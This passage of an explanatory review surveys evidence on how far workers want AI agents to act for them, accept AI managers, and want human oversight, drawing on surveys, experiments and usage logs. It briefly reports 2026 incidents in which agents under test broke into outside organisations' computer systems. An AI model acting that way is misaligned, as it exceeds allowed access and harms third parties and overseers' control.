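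With seven raters, the random error in a task's average is about √(1.254/7), or 0.42 points, while tasks typically differ from one another by only √0.066, or 0.26 points. If every task had a true average of exactly 3, chance would still put about 43% of the tasks above 3, a similar share below it and the rest exactly on it. The real tasks do differ somewhat, but we can conclude little more from the 46.1% than that the typical rating was close to "moderately". The ranking of individual tasks is even less reliable, because an average such as 4.67 or 4.33 could come from just three people.

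Shao and colleagues argue that the differences between tasks are real, and report that the share due to tasks rises to about 40% among the 238 tasks with the clearest signal. But they selected those tasks because their raters agreed with one another and their averages were far from the overall mean, which made a higher share almost inevitable.

What counts as "positive" also depends on the cut-off. The scale starts at "not at all" and has no negative half, so someone who answers 3 wants the AI to take over to a moderate extent. A worker who answered 3 was asked for reasons in favour, but a task counted towards the 46.1% only if its average was above 3. The study later sorts tasks by workers' wishes and by what AI can do, and about 56% fall on the high-desire side, apparently because the cut-off there is slightly lower.

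Recruitment may have made the results more favourable to AI, because people who earn money through online platforms are presumably more at ease with software than most. Of the 1,678 initial participants, 1,060 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 184 from the freelancing platform Upwork. The rest came through LinkedIn, flyers and word of mouth. The team later dropped occupations with fewer than ten respondents. The sample matches the US workforce fairly well by sector but is younger. Shao and colleagues also note that some workers may have withheld honest answers because they worried about their jobs or surveillance.

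### Where workers and AI experts disagree

In the study, 52 AI researchers and engineers also rated the same tasks, with at least two experts on each. They judged whether current AI could do the task and how much human collaboration it would need. Workers and experts chose the same level of the Human Agency Scale for 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level, meaning more human involvement, for 47.5% of tasks, and experts did for the remaining quarter or so.

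Some of the largest gaps between workers and experts were in work like the clerk's. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks mostly chose H2, while the experts mostly chose H1. Financial examiners, who check whether banks and other institutions obey the rules, mostly chose H4, while the experts again chose H1. Transportation planners, by contrast, chose a lower level (H3) than the experts did (H4).

Shao and colleagues conclude that workers generally prefer more human agency than experts consider technically necessary, and that this could cause friction as AI improves. This conclusion is weakened by the fact that workers estimated how much collaboration a task needs rather than how much they wanted. The experts estimated the same thing, so the two groups may simply disagree about the facts. For example, an AI engineer may not know that a third of a clerk's delivery notes are handwritten and wrong,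 and the clerk may not know how well a current model reads handwriting. The experts also did not agree closely with each other. Krippendorff's alpha for their ratings of human involvement was 0.51, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They were also judging the systems of early 2025, and a panel today would probably find less human help necessary.

### How work compares with the rest of life

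A more recent survey covers more aspects of delegation, which helps to separate wanting from needing. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026. All of them had used AI before, and 62% had a positive or very positive attitude to it. Each person judged nine of the survey's 45 short scenarios, one chosen at random from each of nine areas of life. The main question again assumed that an AI could do the whole task. People rated how much of it they would want the AI to do, from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4).

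Work scenarios averaged 1.96, a little below "a moderate amount". Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, 1.51. Respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task in 11.1% of the work scenarios and 25.3% of the communication scenarios.

The work average combines five very different tasks: preparing expense claims, applying for jobs, sorting through job applicants, checking computer logs for security threats, and drafting messages about matters such as performance reviews and pay. An expense claim resembles the clerk's refund, but an agent that sorts applicants affects other people's livelihoods. The scenarios received fewer than 60 ratings each on average, which Wheeler and colleagues considered too few to compare them. Respondents could also rate tasks they had never done, such as hiring, by answering hypothetically.

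People were reluctant to hand over whole tasks but still saw some value in the help. The median respondent would pay $15 for a one-off automated version of a work task, more than for a task in any other area.

Wheeler and colleagues then examined which answers went together across all nine areas. Trust in an AI agent to complete the task was the strongest predictor of wanting more automation. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with wanting 0.47 points more automation, holding the model's other factors constant. So a person who trusted the agent "a lot" would want about one step more automation than someone who trusted it "a little". People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task (0.16 points), expected to save money (0.07 per point), or wanted the AI to take the lead in a joint effort (0.20 per point), though this last preference is nearly the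 same as wanting more automation.

The result for trust also matters for WORKBank. If respondents had fully accepted the premise that the AI could do the whole task, their trust in its ability to do so should have made less difference. Some of them probably answered with the AI they already know in mind. Some people may also be more enthusiastic in general, which would raise both answers, although the model adjusted for overall attitude to AI.

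Wheeler and colleagues also asked how much collaboration the task would need, in nearly the same words as WORKBank. Once the model accounted for the other factors, respondents' answers had no detectable relationship with how much automation they wanted. A respondent could want the AI to do most of a task and still expect it to need plenty of help. A high rating on the Human Agency Scale therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone wants to keep the work.

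Respondents who wanted any automation described in their own words how the AI should go about it. A single researcher coded the 2,156 usable answers and found that 66.2% asked for help or joint work and 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result, with 25.6% doing both. One person wanted an AI to adjust their health routine "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues call this pattern "bounded autonomy" and report that participants often favoured it. Yet only 8.8% of the answers explicitly mentioned a right to review, approve or override what the AI did. The question did not ask about oversight, so this figure is best read as the share who raised it unprompted, and many others may have taken it for granted. People who rejected automation altogether never saw the question.

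### Which tasks people want to keep

Enjoyment is the task feature most consistently linked to whether workers want to hand a task to AI. In WORKBank, workers who enjoyed a task more wanted AI to take it over less, with a rank correlation of −0.28. Workers who were more afraid of losing their jobs also wanted this less (−0.22). Both correlations are modest, and many people would hand over work they like or keep work they dislike. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling also wanted less automation.

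In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) studied work that people find meaningless. They drew on the anthropologist David Graeber, who argued that many people hold "bullshit jobs" that they themselves consider pointless. The team applied his idea to individual tasks, because one job can contain both pointless and meaningful ones. A nurse in their study found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording vital signs less meaningful.

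In the study, 202 US workers gave 620 ratings of 171 tasks they knew well. Five statements measured how pointless a task felt, among them "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change". The workers also answered both WORKBank questions. For each standard deviation increase in pointlessness, workers' wish to have an AI do the task was 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale, and the collaboration they thought necessary was 0.22 points lower.

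Ghia and colleagues say that their model held task and occupation constant. If so, the result comes from people who feel differently about the same task, which would fit the finding that the task explains little of the variation in WORKBank. An employer could not then assume that everyone would be glad to lose the tasks it considers pointless, and would have to ask the people who do them.

Tasks that workers find pointless can also be important to other people. Processing loan applications and drafting legal documents were among the tasks that scored high for pointlessness, but a mistake in either could seriously harm a customer. For the tasks they found most pointless, workers cared less about whether the AI could explain itself and more about speed, simplicity and decisiveness. Ghia and colleagues point out that such tasks may still serve compliance or accountability. A bank that followed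 its staff's wishes might give the most freedom, and the least duty to explain itself, to an agent whose decisions matter a great deal to borrowers.

Personal contact seems to make people more reluctant to hand over a task, but the type of contact matters. Workers in WORKBank said the tasks at H5 depended especially heavily on communication and empathy. The tasks they least wanted to give up included tracing a customer's lost baggage and contacting vendors, but they were very willing to hand over scheduling appointments with tax clients and telling people when to appear in court. In the last two tasks, the message is largely fixed in advance. The clerk might likewise be happy for an agent to send suppliers a standard notice of a shortfall but want to make the awkward phone call herself.

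The evidence that stakes affect how much automation people want is fairly weak. Wheeler and colleagues asked how much each task affected respondents' own long-term well-being or identity, and how much it affected people they cared about. Neither answer predicted how much automation respondents wanted after adjusting for other factors, including trust. Stakes may still matter. If people trust an AI less when a mistake would be serious, and want less automation as a result, the effect of stakes would appear in the model as an effect of trust. The questions also left out some stakes that matter at work, such as losing $500 of the company's money or being reprimanded by the boss. WORKBank combined uncertainty and high-stakes decisions in a single question, so its ratings cannot show which of the two mattered.

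None of the three studies measured reversibility, so the claim that people will delegate reversible decisions more readily is plausible but largely untested by these surveys. There are hints that reversibility matters. For example, one respondent in Wheeler and colleagues' survey wanted an agent to find suitable appointment times but to ask before confirming one. Appointments are easy to cancel, though, so this person may have cared more about having a choice than about being able to undo the booking. A vignette experiment could isolate reversibility, for example by varying whether the clerk has 48 hours to withdraw the agent's settlement.

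### What people let agents do in practice

People may treat a real AI differently from what they say they want when asked about an imaginary one. Most of the evidence of how they behave comes from software development, where agents are most common, and some of it is also self-reported.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026. In its report, *Agents on a leash* (2026), 59% said they used agents at work, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% said they blocked agents from making unapproved changes to systems. The site describes the 63% as "technologists", so it is unclear whether they include the 41% who did not use agents. If they do, and the non-users all answered "never", then only 37% of users (22 of every 59) rarely or never used autopilot. Blocking unapproved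 changes may also reflect an employer's policy more than a personal preference.

Stack Overflow reports that use of agents has nearly doubled since its 2025 survey, when it was 31%. But the share of respondents who used no AI tools also rose, from 14% to 21%, which suggests that different sorts of people answered the two surveys. Our World in Data warns that respondents choose to take part and find the survey mainly through Stack Overflow's own website, blog and email list.

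The 2026 AI Engineering Survey asked whether teams let their agents write data. *85% Reject an AI Boss* (Meyers, 2026) reports the results from 1,053 responses, collected by the software companies Notion and Vercel and the investment firm Amplify Partners. Among teams that used agents, 65% let them write data only with a person in the loop, and 25% let them do so with full autonomy. More than a quarter of the teams that allowed writing therefore did not require a person. These figures are also self-reported, and the respondents work on AI systems. Employees whose records an agent edits might have chosen differently.

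Logs record what users did, but not why. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its products, including the programming agent Claude Code, for *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026). By default, users must approve each action Claude Code takes, but they can switch on automatic approval. According to Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

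Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. According to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki, users with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and experienced users in roughly 9%. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent after a message from the user, and the median turn lasted 45 seconds. Experienced users may rely more on automatic approval and also interrupt more often because they stop checking every step in advance and instead watch the work, stepping in when something looks wrong. In the terms Feng and colleagues use for autonomy, they move from approver towards observer, though they keep much more control than an emergency switch would give them.

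*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real users' coding-agent sessions, offers a check from outside the company. In its Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to the agent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns. Users more often let the agent finish and then told it to correct something, even in sessions where it wrote all the code.

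Per-turn percentages can make this oversight look rarer than it is. If a user interrupts 5% of turns and each turn is equally likely to be interrupted, about 64% of 20-turn sessions will contain at least one interruption (1 − 0.95^20).

The longest stretches of unattended work are growing. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted over 45 minutes by early 2026, up from under 25 a few months earlier. Because the rise was steady across model releases, Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because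 they trusted the agent more or because it made fewer mistakes.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Anthropic sells agents, so this conclusion serves its interests, and users may have good reasons to hold back that don't appear in the logs. The link between experience and automatic approval may not mean that experience builds trust, because people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to continue and may have been more trusting from the start. Workday's claim that exposure to agents drives trust has the same weakness.

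A click on "approve" doesn't show what a user thinks of the agent. Resilient Cyber cites a 93% approval rate for permission requests. Users might have read each request and found nearly all of them harmless, or they might have stopped reading. Someone who switches on automatic approval may trust the agent, or may be tired of the prompts and plan to check the result at the end.

The self-reports and the logs can be reconciled. A programmer who approves every action automatically while watching the screen, ready to interrupt, could truthfully tell Stack Overflow that she never lets the agent run entirely on autopilot. Both kinds of evidence suggest that many users give agents considerable freedom to act but want to be able to intervene. However, programmers' habits are a poor guide to what the purchasing clerk would allow, because programmers can usually test code and restore an earlier version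 before it does any damage, while she cannot unsend an email that accepts $1,500.

Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations in WORKBank with the strongest desire for automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of Anthropic's Claude.ai in December 2024 and January 2025. They take this as a sign of unmet demand. It may be, but the figure would be more informative alongside those occupations' share of the workforce, because small occupations will account for little use even if their members are keen. Claude.ai was also a chatbot, whereas these workers had said they wanted something that would do the task for them.

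### Whether the 2026 incidents changed attitudes

From July 2026, AI developers disclosed incidents in which agents under test had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. None of the surveys described here asked comparable people the same question before and after the disclosures, so they don't show whether employees became more cautious about delegation as a result, though that would be a natural reaction.

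The reader polls that Meyers reports are the closest in timing. On 1 June, 78.3% of respondents said they would not trust autonomous AI at work without real-world proof. On 29 July, 72.8% said that an agent on their work computer should only make suggestions while they clicked the buttons themselves. These results cannot show that caution fell, because the questions differ and each poll drew a separate group of volunteers from a technology newsletter's readers. A person could give the cautious answer to both questions, and someone who wanted proof in June might already have accepted an agent with limited access.

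Stack Overflow's April survey could serve as a baseline if the company repeated its questions about autopilot and unapproved changes. Its annual survey will be harder to use because the wording changed. According to Our World in Data, the company asked about AI tools in the development process until 2025, but in 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents in the respondent's role at work.

Wheeler and colleagues were still collecting answers in July, so they could in principle compare respondents by date. But they first recruited through their own contacts, then turned to Prolific when too few people responded. Later respondents would therefore differ from earlier ones even if nobody had changed their mind about agents.

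## Being managed or judged by an AI system

The purchasing clerk can usually decide whether to let an agent handle a refund, but she has no say over the system that times the clerks and reports the slowest to a supervisor. Workday's figures suggested that many people who accept software as a helper refuse it as a boss, with 75% accepting the first and 30% the second. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) reports that workers' experiences with AI at work are largely positive, but that technologies that monitor and manage staff can increase their stress.

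Someone who refuses an AI boss may still accept AI doing some of a manager's tasks. A clerk might be happy for software to choose her next case, but resent it timing her and be outraged if it fired her.

### Which acts of management people accept

Two surveys asked about these acts separately. For the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), interviewers asked 26,415 people across the EU in April and May 2024 how positively or negatively they saw the use of "digital technologies, including Artificial Intelligence" for eight workplace activities. In June 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 1,126 US adult citizens from its online panel what they would be willing to let AI do. The results appear in *One in five American adults under 30 say they have had an ongoing personal friendship with an AI chatbot*.

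| Act | EU residents, positive (European Commission) | EU residents, negative | US workers, definitely unwilling (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning tasks and setting schedules | 49% | 44% | 31% |
| Rating performance | 36% | 57% | 42% |
| Monitoring | 31% | 63% | 43% |
| Deciding on a raise or promotion | not asked | not asked | 49% |
| Choosing among job applicants | 36% | 57% | 55% (all adults) |
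| Dismissal or layoff | 16% | 78% | 61% |

In both surveys, people objected least to software that organises work and most to software that fires people. The contrast is especially sharp in the Nordic countries. In Finland, 64% were positive about automated task allocation and scheduling, but only 4% about automatic dismissal. In Sweden, 68% were positive about using digital technologies to gather extra information on job applicants, 17% about using them to monitor workers and 3% about using them to fire workers automatically. A general dislike of computers is unlikely to explain such large differences. Attitudes also vary by country, and a third of Poles viewed automatic dismissal positively.

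Neither survey asked separately about discipline. The European Commission mentioned "imposing sanctions" only when it asked whether digital technologies had ever assessed performance in people's own workplaces. 21% said they had, but this measures experience rather than approval.

The European question probably overstates how much people accept automated scheduling. Its definition of digital technologies included smartphones and project management platforms, so a respondent could have pictured a supervisor drawing up the rota on a laptop. Only the item on dismissal contained the word "automatically". YouGov asked about AI in every case, and respondents still objected most to its use for layoffs. However, the YouGov figures in the table leave out everyone who answered "probably not".

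People can also approve of software that helps with scheduling without wanting it to make the final decision. In the European Commission's survey, 49% viewed the use of technology for scheduling positively, and 74% said it would be important to prohibit fully automated decision-making at work. At least 23% of respondents (49 + 74 − 100) must therefore have held both views.

People may object to the word "supervisor" as much as to what the AI does. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 US adults that March. It found that 80% would be unwilling to take a job in which their direct supervisor was an AI program that assigned their tasks and schedules, while 15% would be willing. In the other two surveys, assigning tasks and schedules were the uses of AI that people minded least. Among Gen Z, 82% were unwilling, according to HCAMag's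 *Workers Are Using A.I. They Don't Trust*. Respondents who read "direct supervisor" may have imagined losing their human boss, whereas scheduling software normally leaves the boss in place. But none of the three polls compared wordings with and without "supervisor" on similar people.

Workers who use AI are much more willing to be managed by it. YouGov found that 69% of those who used it at least daily would definitely or probably let it assign their tasks and schedule, 59% would let it evaluate them and 55% would let it monitor them. Among those who never used it, the figures were 14%, 8% and 18%. Using AI may make people less opposed to being managed by it, or people who object to AI may avoid using it.

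None of these polls included a question about a human manager doing the same thing. Few people like being monitored or fired by anyone, so the results don't show how much of the dislike is specific to AI.

### The same decision from a manager and from an algorithm

*Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) compared how people perceive decisions made by managers and by algorithms, using an online experiment in September 2016. In the experiment, 228 people in the United States who did small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk each read one of four short cases, in which either a manager or an algorithm had made the decision.

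In the first case, a factory worker was told which machine part to check. In the others, a barista was called in to work at a few hours' notice, an engineer's job application was screened, and a call-centre worker's performance was rated from recordings. Participants rated how fair the decision was and how much they trusted the decision-maker, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Decision | Fairness: manager | Fairness: algorithm | Trust: manager | Trust: algorithm |
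|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning a task | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Scheduling a shift | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Screening an applicant | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Rating performance | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

Lee described task assignment and scheduling as needing mechanical skills, and screening and rating as needing human ones. People rated the algorithm significantly worse than a manager only on the human-skill tasks. Lee had expected them to consider it fairer on those tasks because it is free of favouritism, but they considered it less fair.

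Fairness ratings also depended on the decision itself. Participants rated the manager's scheduling decision less fair than the algorithm's screening of applicants, mostly because they objected to the short notice.

The finding of "no significant difference" in fairness for task assignment and scheduling doesn't rule out a sizeable penalty for the algorithm, because each version of a case had only about 28 readers. For task assignment, the gap in fairness was 0.31 points with a standard error of about 0.30 (√(0.22² + 0.20²)), so the data are compatible with a true penalty of up to 0.9 points. For scheduling, the penalty could be as high as 1.3 points. Lee also cites an earlier laboratory study with Baykal, in which people divided up a real task and found an algorithm's decisions less fair than decisions made by people.

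The experiment cannot show why participants gave the algorithm low scores for screening and rating. In a pilot test, 21 people said managers would do these tasks better than algorithms. But these are the two decisions that involve judging a person, so a participant who doubted the software's ability and one who found its use insulting would have given similar scores. Participants mentioned both objections. Some thought the algorithm would miss good applicants who had used the wrong keywords, while one said the applicant would feel "like a machine being chosen by a machine".

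Participants were also imagining someone else's job, and they had the software of 2016 in mind. Lee expected people to change their ideas about what only humans can do as technology improved. If people objected only because they doubted the software's competence, the gap for performance ratings should have narrowed since then.

### Working under an AI manager

People who work under an AI manager may react less negatively than people who only imagine one. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a 2024 field experiment on Mechanical Turk in which workers under AI and human management did not differ significantly in performance, motivation, perceived fairness or commitment to future work. Yet in the same study's survey, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI.

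The review describes a gap between attitudes and behaviour, but the two findings may be compatible. People doing small online tasks can leave a bad manager the next day and lose little, whereas permanent employees depend on their manager for their income, references and perhaps their next promotion.

*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers, with pay at stake, attempted the same task in three consecutive rounds under a human manager, one of two versions of an AI manager, or a human and an AI together. Workers who felt unfairly treated in one round were generally less motivated in the next, but this link was weaker under one version of the AI manager than under the human.

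Perceived fairness and motivation also fell under that version. The drop in motivation was small (−0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to −0.01). Motivation did not clearly drop under the other version (−0.07) or the mixed arrangement (−0.04), but the intervals overlap too much to show that any one arrangement was better than another. The weaker link between fairness and motivation is a separate concern. If workers take unfair treatment from software less personally, they may keep working hard under terms they would resent from a human boss, and their employer could mistake their effort for approval.

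### Why people object

The simplest explanation for why people object to being judged by an AI system is that they doubt its competence, and this is also the easiest objection for an employer to address. If this were the only reason, people who knew how often a system made mistakes would not care who made the decision. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this with 1,919 US job seekers. Each chose eight times between two hiring systems, which varied in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered safeguards such as human review after a rejection.

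Job seekers were 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system that involved a human than one in which the AI decided alone. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised a system's chance of being chosen by about 28 points. Job seekers still preferred human involvement when the stated error rates were the same, so unless they disbelieved those rates, avoiding wrongful rejections cannot have been their only reason for wanting a human.

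Human review after a rejection raised a system's chance of being chosen by about 16 percentage points, and Wang and colleagues found that this effect stayed roughly constant across error rates. If applicants valued review only because it could correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when mistakes were three times as common. The researchers conclude that applicants may value such procedures partly for their own sake. The evidence is weaker for having a human make the decision, the feature that mattered most. Its value did not clearly rise with the error rate, but it also failed the researchers' test for staying constant. Participants may also have been thinking of failures that the error rate did not cover, such as discrimination.

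Loss of dignity could also explain some of employees' discomfort with AI managers. The review *AI and jobs* describes five experiments, some with live instructions and feedback from a manager based on the language model GPT-3. Participants felt they had lower status under an algorithmic manager than under a human one, and had more negative emotions. People seem to infer that a job is simple if software can manage it. Doubts about accuracy don't easily explain this result, because participants were judging their own standing rather than the quality of the manager's decisions.

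*Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees*, a survey study, similarly reports that algorithmic evaluation was related to job satisfaction mainly through a feeling that the organisation treated people as less than human, and much less through workload. The study measured only associations, so people who were already unhappy at work may have been more likely to describe their employer as dehumanising.

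An employee can also negotiate with a human boss. The clerk could tell her supervisor that she fell behind because a supplier went bankrupt, and he might take her name off the list. In Lee's scheduling case, one participant complained that the algorithm would have no information about how far the barista had to travel or what plans he had made for the day. This objection is partly about competence, because better software could collect that information, but it is also about power, because a worker may have some influence over a supervisor who needs her goodwill.

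The wish to bargain over decisions is hard to separate from the wish for respect. Wang and colleagues cite a 1990 study in which people judged a procedure fairer if they could speak, even when it was too late to change the decision, which bargaining alone cannot explain. They also cite a 2022 study in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. This suggests that a way to change the outcome can matter more than human contact. A more direct test would compare a sympathetic manager who cannot change the rota with software that grants reasonable requests.

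Fear of surveillance probably explains some of the hostility to monitoring. In the EU, 63% viewed digital monitoring of workers negatively, compared with 44% for task allocation and scheduling. Some of Lee's participants thought even an algorithm assigning maintenance tasks would make workers feel watched. But surveillance cannot explain the largest gap Lee found, where an algorithm's rating of a call-centre worker scored 2.7 points lower for fairness than a manager's. Both ratings were based on recordings of his calls, so he was watched equally closely in each case.

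The evidence is strongest for competence and dignity as reasons people object to being managed or judged by AI. People want accurate decisions, but greater accuracy does not fully remove their preference for a human. Being managed by software can also make them feel less valued. None of these studies separately tests whether people object to losing someone they can negotiate with. Concerns about surveillance explain objections to some acts but not others.

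### When applicants could choose an AI interviewer

In the best-known counterexample, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), a recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants for real jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of those given a choice, 78% picked the AI, according to the paper's abstract as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025).

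*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the firm randomised 67,056 eligible applications. Of these, 53,660 went directly to a human or AI interview, and for the remaining 13,400 or so, applicants could choose between the two. All 48 job postings were for entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

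The AI asked the questions, but human recruiters made the hiring decisions in all three groups, based on the interview and a standardised test. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel describe AI agents as "information-collection technologies". Applicants who chose the AI were choosing how to present themselves to a human judge. The result is therefore compatible with the US job seekers' strong preference for a human decision, and with the 55% of Americans who told YouGov they would definitely not let AI decide on their own job application without human review.

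Applicants may have chosen the AI interviewer for practical reasons. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that they could book AI interviews sooner and that the researchers mentioned convenience as a possible factor. Applicants rated the AI significantly less natural than human interviewers, so they did not choose it because it seemed human, and technical glitches disrupted about 7% of its interviews. Even so, they rated AI-led and human-led interviews similarly overall. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Study finds AI matches humans in conducting job interviews* describes this as better outcomes "without backlash from applicants". That fairly describes reactions to an AI interviewer, but the study did not test reactions to an AI that rejects people.

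Some applicants may also have chosen the AI because they expected to do better with it, even if they were no more comfortable with it. Those with lower test scores were more likely to choose it, and applicants it interviewed were 12% more likely to receive an offer. In a follow-up described in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, Jabarian and Reshidi used the data to model what the choice reveals. If weaker applicants tend to prefer the AI, a recruiter who notices this can count the choice against them. In the model, applicants gain from having the choice if firms ignore it. Firms that count it against applicants without their knowledge hire more accurately, but weaker applicants end up worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

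### What managers say they already let AI decide

Some managers say they already use AI for the decisions that employees least want it to make. The most widely quoted figures come from Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, a poll of 1,342 US managers in June 2025. About 65% used AI at work, and 94% of those used it for decisions about their direct reports. Of the managers who used it for such decisions, 78% used it to determine raises, 77% promotions, 66% layoffs and 64% terminations. Some also let AI make decisions without human input (5% all the time, 16% often and 24% sometimes).

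These percentages are lower as a share of all managers polled. About 61% (0.65 × 0.94) used AI in decisions about their staff, including 47% who used it for promotions and 39% for terminations. "Half of managers" is therefore roughly right for promotions but too high for terminations. About 13% often or always let AI decide without human input.

It is also unclear what the managers meant by letting AI decide. ChatGPT was the main tool for 53% of those who used AI. A manager might ask it which of two employees deserves a raise and follow its advice, but she would normally have to enter the raise in the payroll system herself. Nearly all the managers said they would step in if they disagreed with a recommendation, which suggests that many of them read the recommendations before acting on them. Such decisions have some human supervision, even if the manager hardly thinks about them.

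Resume Builder, a résumé-writing website, commissioned the poll from the online platform Pollfish. Respondents had to be at least 25, with a household income of $75,000 or more and at least an associate degree, so the poll leaves out many supervisors in shops, kitchens and warehouses. The managers also reported their own use of AI, and some could have overstated it to seem up to date.

A similar Pollfish survey for ResumeTemplates.com, *3 in 5 Managers Use AI To Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026), covered 1,000 managers at companies with more than 500 employees. Only managers who already used AI in decisions about their staff were eligible, so the results do not represent managers in general. Of those surveyed, 59% used AI to help decide on layoffs and 58% on firings, and 43% said they had at least occasionally let it make a layoff decision with no human review. These figures cannot be compared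 with those for 2025.

Managers who trusted the software more also gave it more freedom. Among those very confident in its layoff decisions, 80% let it decide unsupervised at least occasionally, compared with 3% of those with no confidence in it.

Workers report much less of this. In the European Commission's 2024 survey, 21% of people with a current or past job said their workplace had used digital technologies to assess performance, and 18% said it had used them to hire. The European figures are older and cover every kind of job, which accounts for some of the difference. But a third of employed respondents said they didn't know how their employer used such technologies to manage staff, and few employees would find out if their manager asked a chatbot about their raise.

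## What human oversight workers want, and whether it works

Human oversight is any arrangement by which a person can approve, watch, stop, review or reverse what an AI system does. These arrangements give power to different people at different times, but surveys tend not to distinguish between them. For example, an employer that promises "human oversight" of decisions about raises might tell an employee that her manager asked a chatbot about hers, or it might only expect the manager to read the chatbot's answer before acting on it. If she doesn't know about the chatbot, she can't object to its advice.

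### Five things called oversight

Suppose again that a supplier who owes $2,000 offers the clerk's refund agent $1,500 to close the dispute. If the agent needs prior approval, it waits until the clerk accepts or rejects the offer. This is the only form of oversight that rules out an unsupervised decision, but it can cause long delays, because the claim has to wait while the clerk is on holiday.

Notice means knowing that an agent acted. For example, the agent accepts the offer and then messages the clerk, or logs the settlement where she can read it. Notice alone doesn't let her change anything, but without it she has little chance of correcting or contesting what the agent did.

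The power to step in lets her pause the agent, stop it or take over while it is working. If the agent answers the supplier within a second, a stop button will be too late for this settlement, though it may be in time for the next fifty. She can also step in only if she is watching or the agent alerts her.

In after-the-fact review, a person examines decisions that have already taken effect. An auditor might read every settlement or a sample, correct those the company can still reverse, and lower the amount the agent may concede in future. If the supplier refuses to reopen the settlement, the company still loses $500.

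The right to appeal belongs to the person the decision affects. Suppose the system that times the clerks ranks one of them among the slowest. A supervisor could review the ranking on the company's behalf without ever speaking to her. If she had a right of appeal, she could explain that a supplier's bankruptcy had held her up, and someone with the power to change the ranking would have to answer her.

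A clerk who delegates a decision to an AI agent can approve, watch, stop and review the agent's work herself. When a system makes a decision about her, her employer usually holds those powers, and she may only be able to appeal.

The usual labels don't make these differences clear. Deloitte, a consultancy, describes people "on the loop" as overseeing an AI system's results and people "in the loop" as passing work back and forth with it. TeamViewer, which sells software for managing and repairing computers remotely, uses "human in the loop" for anyone who reviews, approves or intervenes in its 2026 survey report, *Path to the Autonomous Digital Workplace*. An employer that promises a human in the loop could therefore mean anything from an occasional audit to a signature before every payment.

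### Which forms workers ask for

Sapio Research surveyed 4,200 people for TeamViewer in the spring of 2026, half managers and half employees who don't manage anyone. It asked them to choose how much control they wanted AI to have.

| Preferred arrangement | Share |
|---|---|
| I make all decisions myself | 18% |
| AI gives insights and recommendations but does not act | 43% |
| AI acts once I have reviewed and approved the action | 28% |
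| AI takes actions that the IT team has approved in advance | 7% |
| AI acts in the background to fix problems before they affect me | 4% |

In the top three rows, which account for 89% of respondents, AI takes no action without the respondent's decision. CIO Dive reports that the other 11% are comfortable with AI taking actions they have not reviewed and approved. By this measure, most people want to approve AI's actions beforehand or don't want it to act at all.

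The people in the top two rows preferred AI to take no action, but TeamViewer's press release *75% of employees use AI daily, but 61% want human oversight* (2026) describes them as preferring human oversight before AI takes action. The headline figure leaves out the 28% in the third row, who did ask for oversight before an action.

Demand for notice is also fairly strong. Asked what would make autonomous action more acceptable, 36% of respondents chose notifications before major changes and 33% chose a visible record of what the AI had done. An option to undo the AI's actions was chosen by 31%, and an emergency stop or pause by 24%. The most popular answer, at 39%, was strong security and privacy protection, and 36% wanted clear limits on what AI could access. These last two safeguards restrict what an agent can do even when nobody is monitoring it. As with BCG's list of concerns, the figures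 are better for ranking the options than for measuring how many people want each one, because someone who did not choose the emergency stop, for example, may have taken it for granted.

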